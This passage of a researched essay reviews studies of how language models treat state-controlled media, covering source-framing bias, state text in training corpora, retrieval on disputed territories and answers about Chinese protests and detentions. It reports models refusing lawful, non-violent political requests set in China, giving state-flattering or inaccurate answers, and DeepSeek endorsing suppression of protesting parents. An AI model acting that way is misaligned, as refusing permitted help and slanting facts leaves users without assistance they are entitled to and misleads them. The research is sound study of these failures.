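Some experiments do name real countries. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only what they told the model about each text's author. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others described the author as "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, or an AI model. A peer-reviewed version, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, appeared in *Science Advances* that November.

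With no author named, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of models. It fell for all four models when the author was given as "a person from China". DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On politics and international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

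DeepSeek's explanations suggest that these numbers reflect expectations about what a Chinese person should believe, rather than distrust of Chinese sources. It gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85 per cent when the author was "a person", and 0 per cent when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should hold to the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The same change of author lowered the score for a defence of press freedom from 95 to 20 per cent. Germani and Spitale argue that the models associate people with their government's position and mark a statement down when it departs from that position. They add that post-training could also have led the models to repeat official views on sensitive subjects.

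If models treated factual reports this way, it would most hurt people who contradict an authoritarian government from inside the country. A Chinese doctor who disputes the health ministry's figures takes a risk by speaking, which is usually a reason to take her more seriously. But if a model predicts that she will agree with the ministry, it might rate her report as less credible than an anonymous stranger's. This is an extrapolation, because the study used private individuals' statements, which were mostly opinions, and agreeing with an opinion is different from judging whether a report is true.

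The effect also varies by topic and isn't limited to authoritarian countries. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare was 95 per cent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 per cent when attributed to "a person from the USA", because the case didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement was slightly higher for statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly lower for those attributed to Americans. On environmental topics, Germani and Spitale found no visible bias against Chinese authors. A model's reaction to nationality isn't necessarily based on whether a country's press is free.

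### Recognising state outlets

News outlets resemble ministries more than private individuals do. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models pairs of news articles with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which article they would publish. An outlet's score is the share of its comparisons in which the model chose its article, so a model that ignored the names would give every outlet about 50 per cent.

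The larger models mostly took them into account. Across 60 American, European and Chinese outlets, the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, was 14.3 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.6 for a small DeepSeek model. When the researchers directly asked the models to rank outlets on their journalistic standards, the standard deviations rose to 28.8 and 7.2, so these models' stated preferences, too, were stronger than those their scores showed.

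Telling models to ignore these preferences had little effect in a test by Khan and colleagues, which used real articles on 3,855 news events. The instruction not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources at times strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. A company that wants its model to disregard who published a claim probably needs to hide the publisher's name.

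The study wasn't designed to separate state control from nationality. Khan and colleagues grouped the outlets in this set only by region, and the 20 Chinese outlets include Xinhua and People's Daily as well as the financial news group Caixin. A low average for the Chinese outlets could mean that a model discounts either state media or anything Chinese.

The researchers also found that models can adjust their trust in a source to the subject, which is encouraging for people who want models to weigh claims case by case. When the models chose papers for a university seminar, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 per cent of its comparisons on medical papers, but 19 per cent on papers about computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets, where a model would need this flexibility to believe a state agency about the terms of a decree but not about a shooting.

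Whether a model recognises a source can also depend on how the name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 per cent of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53 per cent when given the handle @apfactcheck. A model might likewise identify a broadcaster as government-owned from its full name but not from its web address or abbreviation.

Siskind, who counted chatbots' citations of state-aligned outlets, also tested whether models could identify those outlets. Her team gave several models the study's list of media sources and asked which were state-aligned. Claude missed Iran's state-owned Press TV and the Palestinian Authority's WAFA. It also missed The Palestine Chronicle, which FDD links to Hamas and Iran, and the Nigerian paper This Day, which FDD links to the Chinese Communist Party. It added Prensa Latina, Cuba's state news agency,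 which wasn't on the list.

Press TV is a clear failure. The other cases are less clear because FDD decided which answers were correct, and a reader could dispute its account of This Day. Prensa Latina is a state agency, so Claude was right about the outlet but made a mistake with the list. Siskind gives no error rate, and a model can overlook an outlet in a long list that it would classify correctly if asked about it alone. The test is a reason not to let a model compile a company's blocklist unsupervised. It doesn't show how much information a model has about state media, or whether it uses that information when it answers a question.

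### An experiment on ministries

None of these studies attributes the same factual claim to the ministries of different governments and compares the model's answers with a known truth. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to build. A researcher could invent a protest, so that she knows what happened, and write a short file about it containing an interior ministry's statement and sometimes other documents. The prompts would attribute the statement to the interior ministry of Norway, India, Hungary, Venezuela, Iran or China and change nothing else.

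The claims should differ in how much the ministry gains from them. It might announce the hours of a curfew, say that only three protesters died, or admit that its officers shot unarmed people. A model that deferred to official sources would be equally confident in a given claim whichever ministry made it. A model that discounted state-controlled sources would trust Iran's ministry less on all three claims. A model that weighed each claim would distinguish between the ministries mainly on the low death toll.

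The researcher could then add a hospital register listing forty names. If the model's confidence in the figure of three fell for Iran but did not change for Norway, the model would be deferring to Norway.

Iran and Norway differ in many ways besides press freedom, so the experiment should also vary the regime while keeping the country the same. The researcher could attribute the statement to Argentina's interior ministry and date it either 1978, when a military junta ruled, or 2018. She could also invent a country and change one sentence of its description, so that either its newspapers publish their own casualty counts or the government has closed them all.

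Invented events can't show how much less a model should trust Iran's ministry, because the researcher decides how often the ministry is wrong. To measure that, the researcher would need real official claims that courts or independent counts later settled. The claims would have to date from after the model's training data ends, so that the model couldn't have memorised the outcomes. The researcher could then grade the model's confidence with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the model gave and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false). Lower scores are better. If a ministry's claim proves false, a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 scores 0.81, and a model that gave it 0.3 scores 0.09.

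She should run all of these tests in several languages. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports tests on models that take images as well as text. Their answers used state-aligned framing in 16.0 per cent of cases when the prompt was in Chinese and 5.9 per cent when it was in English, and the rate was higher in Chinese for every model tested. The models refused slightly less often in Chinese, so the difference came from how they described things. A model could therefore pass the ministry test in English and fail it in the ministry's own language.

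Testing six ministries with three claims, two sets of evidence and five languages would take 180 prompts per event. Eighty events would take 14,400 prompts, slightly fewer than the 14,880 that Schuster and colleagues used to compare one pair of source types. Translation would probably take longer than running the prompts, because translators would have to avoid putting part of a state narrative into the question, for example by choosing "riot" over "protest".

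## How state-controlled media shapes answers without any deference rule

The experiment on ministries would show how a model treats an official named in the prompt, but many conversations don't name one. When a user asks in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, for example, the model answers based on its pretraining text or search results. If a government wrote or selected much of that text, deleting every instruction to trust officials might hardly change the answer.

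*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of this effect. The first five centre on China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries. The paper uses *state-coordinated media* to mean news text that a state scripts or selects and that then spreads through many outlets. Nobody has to intend the effect. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that the results are not evidence that AI companies set out to please governments, or that governments run their media with chatbots in mind.

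### State text in a Chinese training corpus

China's Publicity Department, which directs the press for the Communist Party, scripts articles that newspapers then print almost word for word. In earlier work, researchers identified these articles by looking for large clusters of newspapers that carried the same text. *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from Stanford's centre on China's economy and institutions (SCCEI), notes that shared content such as weather reports rarely forms clusters that large, and that the researchers checked the pattern against leaked propaganda directives. The share of scripted material in Party newspapers rose from 6.1 per cent in 2012 to 7.8 per cent in 2022, and passed 50 per cent on some politically sensitive days. Commercial newspapers also carried scripted material, at somewhat lower rates.

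For the first *Nature* study, the team searched CulturaX for these scripted articles and for articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's official study app. CulturaX is an open multilingual dataset of web text with 189.5 million Chinese documents. The team had to use an open dataset because companies don't disclose the training data for their commercial models.

The project's website describes the matching in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* A program splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measures how far they coincide with the sequences in each state article. If every sequence occurs once and counts equally, the measure, called cosine similarity, is:

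similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document × sequences in article)

A score of 0.2 or more counts as a match. Two texts with 400 sequences each must share 80 to reach it. A web page with 100 sequences, all copied from an article with 2,500, would just pass, since 100 / √(100 × 2,500) = 0.2. But a page with 1,600 sequences that quotes 100 of an article's 400 would score only 0.125. The method finds pages that consist mostly of state text and misses long pages that quote a little of it. It also can't distinguish approval from criticism, so a dissident's page that reprints a full editorial to mock it would count as a match.

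The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. The rate was far higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and reached 24 per cent for keywords about Party plenums, the full meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Recipes, phone reviews and similar pages make up much of any web corpus and lower the overall rate. The higher figure matters more for political answers, because a model learns about plenums mostly from documents that discuss them.

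Waight and colleagues also point out that documents matching state text are about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because they count state text wherever it appears but count Wikipedia's text only on its own site, and other sites copy Wikipedia too.

State text also spreads beyond the outlets that first publish it. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like ordinary background text. A crawler may then collect it from the website of a school or property firm, or from somebody's blog.

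### From the corpus into the model

Companies might have filtered state text out of their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised it. The team picked 2,000 short phrases, half distinctive of state-coordinated media and half distinctive of general web text in CulturaX. They gave each model the first half of each phrase and asked it to continue.

According to *Memorization Evidence*, an answer counted as memorised if its normalised edit distance from the real ending was below 0.4. This distance is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the ending, so an answer could have at most three wrong characters for a ten-character ending. The five models in the original study, versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, completed the state phrases 3 to 10 per cent of the time, which matched or exceeded their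 rate on the general phrases.

This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, though political slogans are formulaic, and a model may sometimes produce the right ending without having memorised it. The test also can't show where a model learned the phrase. For a developer's rule, a phrase learned from a property firm's website counts as state text just as much as one learned from Xinhua, although its origin is harder to trace.

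A model can memorise a slogan without changing its opinions, so the third study tested directly whether training on state-controlled media changes them. The team took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections: scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled media, or ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then asked each new version and the original about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared the answers in pairs. If the extra training made no difference, the new version's answer would be more favourable in about half of the pairs.

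After extra training on 6,400 scripted articles, a language model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China than its earlier answers in nearly 80 per cent of pairs. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, gives an example. Before the extra training, the model answered that China is an autocratic country whose power is concentrated in the central government. Afterwards, it answered that China is not autocratic and that its socialist system is a form of democracy.

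*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that scripted news, other state-controlled news and ordinary web text all made the answers more favourable. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, perhaps because the ordinary web also contains state text and self-censorship. But scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then web text, which is hard to explain unless the content of the articles matters.

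The experiment probably exaggerates the effect that the same number of articles would have in a normal training run. The researchers warn that a model is more sensitive to documents it has seen recently, and the state articles came last in this experiment. Llama 2 was also trained mostly on English, so it had seen relatively little Chinese text that could outweigh them. The win rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not by how much, so adding one favourable adjective to every answer would be enough for a perfect score.

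The training also changed answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese. Those scripts share characters with the articles' simplified Chinese, so the model processes some of the same tokens. A government's text can therefore affect the answers given to people who live under another government, such as users in Taiwan.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

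If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues had nine human annotators compare pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, the annotators judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. For questions on other topics, the results did not differ meaningfully from chance, which rules out the explanation that the model is simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

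Researchers who write their own questions may unintentionally choose ones that bring out the effect. The team therefore repeated the comparison with questions real people had asked, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The pattern held, with language models as the judges. In the automated audits, it also extended to questions about Russia and North Korea, which would make sense if the Chinese press covers both governments favorably.

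These audits can't rule out that a model may infer from a question in Chinese that the user lives in China, and adjust its answer to the beliefs such a user is likely to hold. Germani and Spitale found something similar when DeepSeek marked down a statement supporting Taiwan's independence on the grounds that a Chinese person should not hold that view. The Llama 2 experiment shows that state text alone can make answers more favourable, but not how much of the gap in GPT-3.5 came from state text and how much from adjusting to the presumed user.

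The 75.3 per cent can't be read as an error rate, because a favourable answer isn't necessarily false. The judges chose which of two answers reflected more positively on a leader or institution, and nobody checked either answer against the facts. An answer about China's government that opens with high-speed rail is more flattering than one that opens with censorship, even if every sentence in both is true. The measure also uses English answers as its baseline, and English-language writing on China may at times be harsher than the facts warrant. The answer that China is not an autocracy, however, is a substantive error by almost any political scientist's definition.

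The *Nature* article was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the time it appeared the companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The team reran its audits on newer models and published the results on the project's website. In *Model Audit*, nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, answered 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions in six nations. All nine still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

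Newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases than older ones did. Part of that rise may come from the longer answer limit, since the newer models had 256 tokens in which to produce a match and the older ones had only 64. The team now counts a match anywhere in the answer, rather than only at the beginning, and rescored the older models the same way. Comparisons within each model are more reliable because state phrases and general phrases get the same treatment, and in most of these comparisons the completion rate is still higher for state phrases.

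DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows why the language gap is a poor measure of a model's overall slant. Its Chinese answer about China was the more favourable one in only 59 per cent of comparisons, which looks like near-neutrality. In fact its English answers were already full of praise, and described the political system with the Party's own phrase, "whole-process people's democracy". In *Cross-Model Audit*, the team compared different models in the same language and put all of them on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times the average model's. Odds of 40 to 1 are a probability of

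40 / (40 + 1) ≈ 98 per cent.

A company that tested only for consistency between languages would have passed the model. The model's slant may come more from post-training under Chinese rules than from the web text that all these models learned from, and the audit can't separate the two effects.

Refusals make the newer results harder to interpret. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent of the questions in one or both languages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.8 per cent. The original study sent refusals to the judge, and they usually lost, but the rerun dropped any question that a model refused in either language. This is reasonable, because a refusal to discuss Xi Jinping neither praises nor criticises him. But models probably refuse the most sensitive questions, so the rerun may miss the cases where answers differ most between languages.

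### Thirty-seven countries

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern appears outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of the national language, so most text in that language comes from people who live under one government. Spanish or Arabic would not work for this test, because no single government controls most of what people write in them.

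The team asked about 135 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the answers as before. They then compared each country's result with its World Press Freedom Index score. Where the press was less free, the models were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little between languages, and sometimes the national-language answers were slightly more critical. Newer models follow the same pattern, according to *Cross-National Audit*, although DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions.

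The researchers call this result correlational because they observed existing differences between countries and did not run an experiment. Turkmenistan, one of the countries with an unfree press, differs from a rich democracy in many other ways. There is far less Turkmen text on the web, so a model may answer in vague, polite generalities that a judge reads as favourable. Developers do most of their safety training in widely used languages, and the translation software may soften criticism. Any of these could produce some of the correlation even if the training data contained no state newspapers.

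The China studies make the causal reading more plausible by showing each step for one country. Chinese state text appears in an open corpus of the kind developers use, and commercial models can complete phrases from it. Adding more of this text to one model's training data made its answers more favourable, and did so more than adding other Chinese text. Commercial models also answer more favourably in Chinese than in English, as expected if state text has this effect, on both the researchers' questions and real users' questions. If the same mechanism works elsewhere, we would expect a correlation like the one across 37 countries.

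Nobody has run the decisive experiment, which would train a commercial model twice, with and without state text, and compare its answers. Nor has anyone traced the steps for Vietnam or Turkmenistan. An easier test would use a country where the government took over the press within a few years while the language stayed the same. If models trained on text from before the takeover were less favourable to the government in that language than models trained on later text, differences between languages could not be the reason. For now, there is strong evidence that state text can cause this pattern, but weaker evidence about how much of the pattern it does cause.

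### How much of the web is state media

The matching study covered only the Chinese text in one corpus, CulturaX. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state media worldwide. They found the web addresses of the outlets on State Media Monitor's list and extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets built from Common Crawl. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. "State media" here includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, which Li and colleagues class as independent.

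The 118 million state-media pages include many repeats, because the datasets remove duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. Counting each address once leaves 58 million. The English part shrinks most, from 79 million to 21 million, so a model trained on all of it would process the average English state-media page nearly four times.

Controlled outlets' share of the state-media pages in English crawls rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025 (or from 33 to 82 per cent with the Monitor's 2022 labels). Growth in controlled pages explains only part of the rise, which happened in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady, raising the controlled share to about 60 per cent. In late 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages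 changed much less. Li and colleagues conclude that independent publishers had begun to block crawlers.

Suppose a crawl holds 60 controlled pages and 40 independent ones. If the 60 stay and the 40 fall to between 4 and 5, the controlled share is

60 / 64.5 ≈ 93 per cent,

without one new page of propaganda. State media of every kind also made up very little of the English web, at 0.36 per cent of pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives the controlled outlets' share of all English pages:

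2013: 0.36 per cent × 0.39 ≈ 0.14 per cent

2025: 0.19 per cent × 0.93 ≈ 0.18 per cent

So controlled outlets take up only slightly more of the English corpus than they did twelve years earlier. By the same calculation, the share from independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. English-language models have mostly lost text from broadcasters such as the BBC. Siskind suggested, but didn't test, that chatbots cite state outlets so often because those outlets allow crawlers, and these figures fit that explanation. They leave out private newspapers, which may do more than public broadcasters to balance a state's account.

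A share below 1 per cent can still matter, for the same reason that a figure of 1.64 per cent could hide one of 24 per cent. Li and colleagues note that news would be a better denominator than the whole web, though they didn't calculate that share. Volume also differs greatly between governments. In a case study, they extracted factual claims from 215,984 English-language articles by Russian state outlets and 4,066 by Ukrainian ones, then sorted the claims into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 topics contained claims only from Russian outlets, and many of these had little to do with Ukraine, such as the Libyan civil war. A developer who considered only Russian text on Crimea would miss most of what Russia's outlets publish for foreigners.

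In small languages, state media supply a large share of web text, including 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian pages. The Uyghur figure counts outlets of any state, but 58.5 per cent of those pages come from outlets labelled "controlled", or about 10 per cent of all Uyghur pages. FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 Uyghur pages, about 30,000 of them from state outlets, and a government could add another 30,000 without much effort. A high share isn't in itself a sign of propaganda, though. State media supply 7.7 per cent of the pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and 6.8 per cent of those in Māori, all from independent public broadcasters that keep those languages on the web.

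### Searching state media about disputed borders

State text can also enter an answer through retrieval. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in which a model had to pick the country a territory belongs to. They asked about each territory in English and in the claimants' languages, so the questions on Crimea came in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Before answering, the model received the articles that a search program ranked closest to the question.

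The researchers varied which articles the search could find. In one arrangement, a question in Russian brought up only articles from Russian state outlets, which imitates a language in which one state publishes most of the news. In another, the search covered the state media of all the claimants. They ran each arrangement once with the outlets' English articles, written mainly for foreigners, and once with articles in the countries' own languages. For comparison, the models also answered with Wikipedia articles and with no articles.

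A model that read only one country's outlets moved towards that country's claims. Li and colleagues measured the resulting bias as the relative difference between two rates of agreement with Wikipedia, one for questions in the language of the country that controls the territory and one for questions in the other claimants' languages. If a model agreed with Wikipedia on 80 per cent of the first kind and 40 per cent of the second (invented numbers), the bias would be

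(80 − 40) / 40 = 100 per cent.

With one country's English articles, the bias was above 100 per cent for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. The English articles had a stronger effect than the articles for domestic readers, even though the question was in the domestic language. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because governments make their claims more forcefully when writing for foreigners or because models give more weight to English text.

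Every model's answers were less biased and more consistent across languages when it was given all the claimants' outlets at once than when it was given only one country's. This is encouraging for developers who want a model to compare official accounts, since it suggests that a second government's version acts as a check on the first.

Li and colleagues also report that state media made the models less factual, but this is hard to interpret because they measured factuality as agreement with Wikipedia. Reading state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while reading Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8, as expected. When sovereignty is in dispute, an encyclopedia entry is a fair summary of who holds the land and who recognises their claim, but it can't be a fact in the way a death toll is. The best answer about Crimea is that Russia controls it and most states regard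 it as part of Ukraine, and a model that has to name one country can't give that answer.

Li and colleagues also used old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024) to compare their results with earlier work. Newer systems may handle one-sided sources better. Ordinary search results also mix state outlets with newspapers and encyclopedias, so users will seldom get answers based on state outlets alone, except when they ask in a language like Turkmen, where there may be little else to find.

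### What a rule about sources can reach

If models already lean towards a government when answering in its language, a rule of deferring to that country's officials would strengthen the lean, not just make it explicit. It would do so in exactly the languages where people have least access to other accounts. The rule would do more good when a question is in one country's language but about another country. A user who asks in Russian about a Latvian election may get an answer influenced by Russian state media, and an instruction to rely on Latvia's electoral commission would correct it.

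For those who would discount state-controlled sources, the trouble is that state text also circulates on ordinary websites. Suppose a developer deleted every Chinese page on gov.cn and chinacourt.org, the government and court sites that the Waight team counted. They hold 1.65 per cent of the CulturaX documents whose web address is known, so the filter would remove

141.1 million × 0.0165 ≈ 2.3 million documents.

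The filter would miss any scripted article that a newspaper or blog had reprinted on its own site. Much of what it removed would presumably be court business and local notices, which are the safest state material for a model to learn from.

Li and colleagues searched FineWeb-2 by web address and found that state media made up 0.2 per cent of its Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX by text and found eight times that share. The ratio is rough because the datasets and lists of sources differ, but a search by address misses state media text copied to other sites.

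A developer who wants to remove copied state media could also filter by text, using the same five-word matching as the researchers. This would catch a Party editorial on a property firm's website, but it would miss paraphrases and translations, and it would delete a dissident's mocking reprint along with the original. It also requires a full collection of what the state has published, including the pages that a blocklist discards. Tilde's topic filter could remove copied text too, but only by discarding whole subjects. The loss of independent broadcasters from the crawls also strengthens the case for paying them for access.

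Down-ranking and labels work only when a model searches, and both identify state media by web address. A scripted article on the People's Daily site therefore gets a warning, but a copy on a site nobody has classified looks like an independent report confirming it.

To weigh a claim on its evidence, a model also needs to know where the claim came from. When a ministry's bulletin turns up in its search results, the model can consider what the ministry knows and stands to gain. It usually can't do this for a claim it absorbed from fifty unattributed pages, because pretraining, in Stewart's words, makes models "separate the message from the messenger". Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the *Nature* article's term for the result, "laundering".

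A few remedies work without identifying the source of what a model learned. One is to have the model search before it answers a political question, so that it has named documents to compare with what it learned. Another is to have it attribute the state's set phrases. State scripts repeat these phrases so that people will recognise them, so a model can recognise them too. By attributing "whole-process people's democracy" to the Party, a model can correct for the source without knowing which page the phrase came from. OpenAI's instruction to avoid subjective terms except in quotation is a step toward such a rule.

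A model could also answer a question in two languages and treat a difference between the answers as a warning. This check takes little computation and would have flagged many of the answers about China in the audits. It doesn't show which answer is right, and it fails when both answers have the same slant, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Detecting a shared slant requires comparing the answers with those of other developers' models, which may have been trained on the same web text.

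The researchers ask companies to be more open about their training data. Outsiders can run the full matching study on CulturaX, down to the individual page, but only the companies can run it on the training data for ChatGPT or Claude. Until they do, outsiders have to infer what that data contains from how the models complete partial slogans and from the tone of their answers.

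## What models say about protests, detentions and emergency decrees

Waight and colleagues measured how favourable a model's answers were to a government, but not whether they were accurate. Other researchers have asked models about particular protests and prisoners and examined the content of the answers.

Suppose police in a capital shot several unarmed people on Sunday night, and a user asks a chatbot what happened. The answer can go wrong in four ways. The model may refuse to discuss the subject. It may omit the shooting and describe only the ban on gatherings that followed. It may adopt the state's wording and call the protest a riot. Or it may assert a false official claim, such as that the crowd fired first. A refusal may serve the government as well as the other three do, but it isn't deference, because the model makes no claim about what happened. It is also the only failure the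 user can easily notice. Auditors often combine several of these behaviours into one failure rate, but a rate of 60 per cent means something quite different if most of the failures are refusals.

### Protests

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China's censors had deleted from social media. The topics include the 2011 protests in Wukan, the Tiananmen massacre and many jailed activists. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

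When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. In their supplement, Pan and Xu report that BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements such as Tiananmen, then on ethnic issues such as the Uyghurs and Tibetans, then on protests and other mass incidents. It seldom refused questions about leaders and policies. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it contained certain keywords and was no longer than 100 characters, so longer evasions were counted as answers.

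Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, which miss the key components of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, has to say that she is a journalist and mention her arrest. DeepSeek's rate was about 22 per cent, and the American models' rates ran from 6 to 10. BaiChuan's was 8.32 per cent, which looks no worse than the American models, but BaiChuan had refused most of the questions. If the total includes refusals, then among the questions it did answer the rate was

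8.32 / (100 − 60.23) ≈ 21 per cent.

Some of the inaccurate answers left out important facts. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model omitted the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that "no official information" in China identified him as one. That comes close to open deference, because it treats the state's silence as a reason to doubt the description. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. This answer hides Liu's dissent but doesn't repeat anything Chinese officials claim, and it may just be the kind of mistake that weak models make about anyone.

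The questions are worded differently in Chinese and English, which complicates comparisons between the two languages. The Chinese question about 1989 refers to the "June Fourth incident", while the English one refers to the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". For Tibet in 1959, the Chinese question uses a word for riots or unrest, and the English one uses "uprising". A model that merely repeats the question's wording will sound more like the government in Chinese than in English. The comparison between Chinese and American models is safer, because they all received the same questions.

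People also ask chatbots for help with political activity, and there researchers can change the country and leave everything else alone. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent activity, each in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. Only the city names and the word for the government differed. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They refused the English requests at these rates:

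| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about doing the same in Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to officially approved channels.

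The American models also refused far more often when the request concerned China, so someone planning a lawful petition in Shanghai gets less help from them than someone planning the same petition in Atlanta. The danger an organiser would face in China may explain the refusals, but Liu and colleagues didn't test the reason.

The Chinese models also refused more often when the user wanted to organise other people. Averaged over the three settings, they refused 32.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion and 59.7 per cent of requests to mobilise others. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people even when the aim was to support the government, which would not happen if the models simply took their views from officials. The result fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could lead people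 to act together.

The models are less selective than those censors. They refused 41.7 per cent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify such requests, the three that never refused to do so correctly labelled them as non-mobilising 95.2 per cent of the time. So the refusals don't come from an inability to tell criticism from organising.

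In Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from about 62 points to about 20. But evasive answers, such as heavily qualified advice or a referral to official channels, rose from 2 to 23 per cent of political answers. Counting only refusals would make the models seem to have become much more helpful. The Chinese-language figures are preliminary because two AI reviewers coded the answers and nobody had yet settled their disagreements.

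Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence for the broader claim that Chinese models are especially prone to refuse political requests. They compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with equally harmful non-political ones. Chinese models refused more often than American models, by a margin 18.4 points larger on the political requests than on the non-political ones. But labelling the eight models "Chinese" and "American" at random would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

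A model can do more harm by answering than by refusing. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked DeepSeek about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, the model supported the suppression of protesting parents and defended limits on press coverage as a way to prevent "unnecessary social panic". A local official might give that justification, but the model offered it as its own view. This is only one case, but if researchers had counted only refusals, the response would have counted as a success because the model answered.

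### Detentions

Models built outside China can also describe the country's treatment of minorities in terms that suit its government. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked ChatGPT to "tell me about the Uyghur people" in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The two prompts had the same words and grammar.

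In Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT described the Uyghurs' language, religion, farming, dances and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations between Uyghurs and Han people". In Traditional Chinese, it wrote that the government surveilled and oppressed them, held them in concentration camps and was committing genocide.

A reader could finish the Simplified answer without learning that the state had detained anyone, even if every sentence in it were true. The Traditional answer is far more informative, but it states the genocide as fact when governments and lawyers disagree over the term. The United Nations human rights office wrote of possible crimes against humanity in its 2022 report on Xinjiang. A better answer would state the mass detentions as fact and say who calls them genocide.

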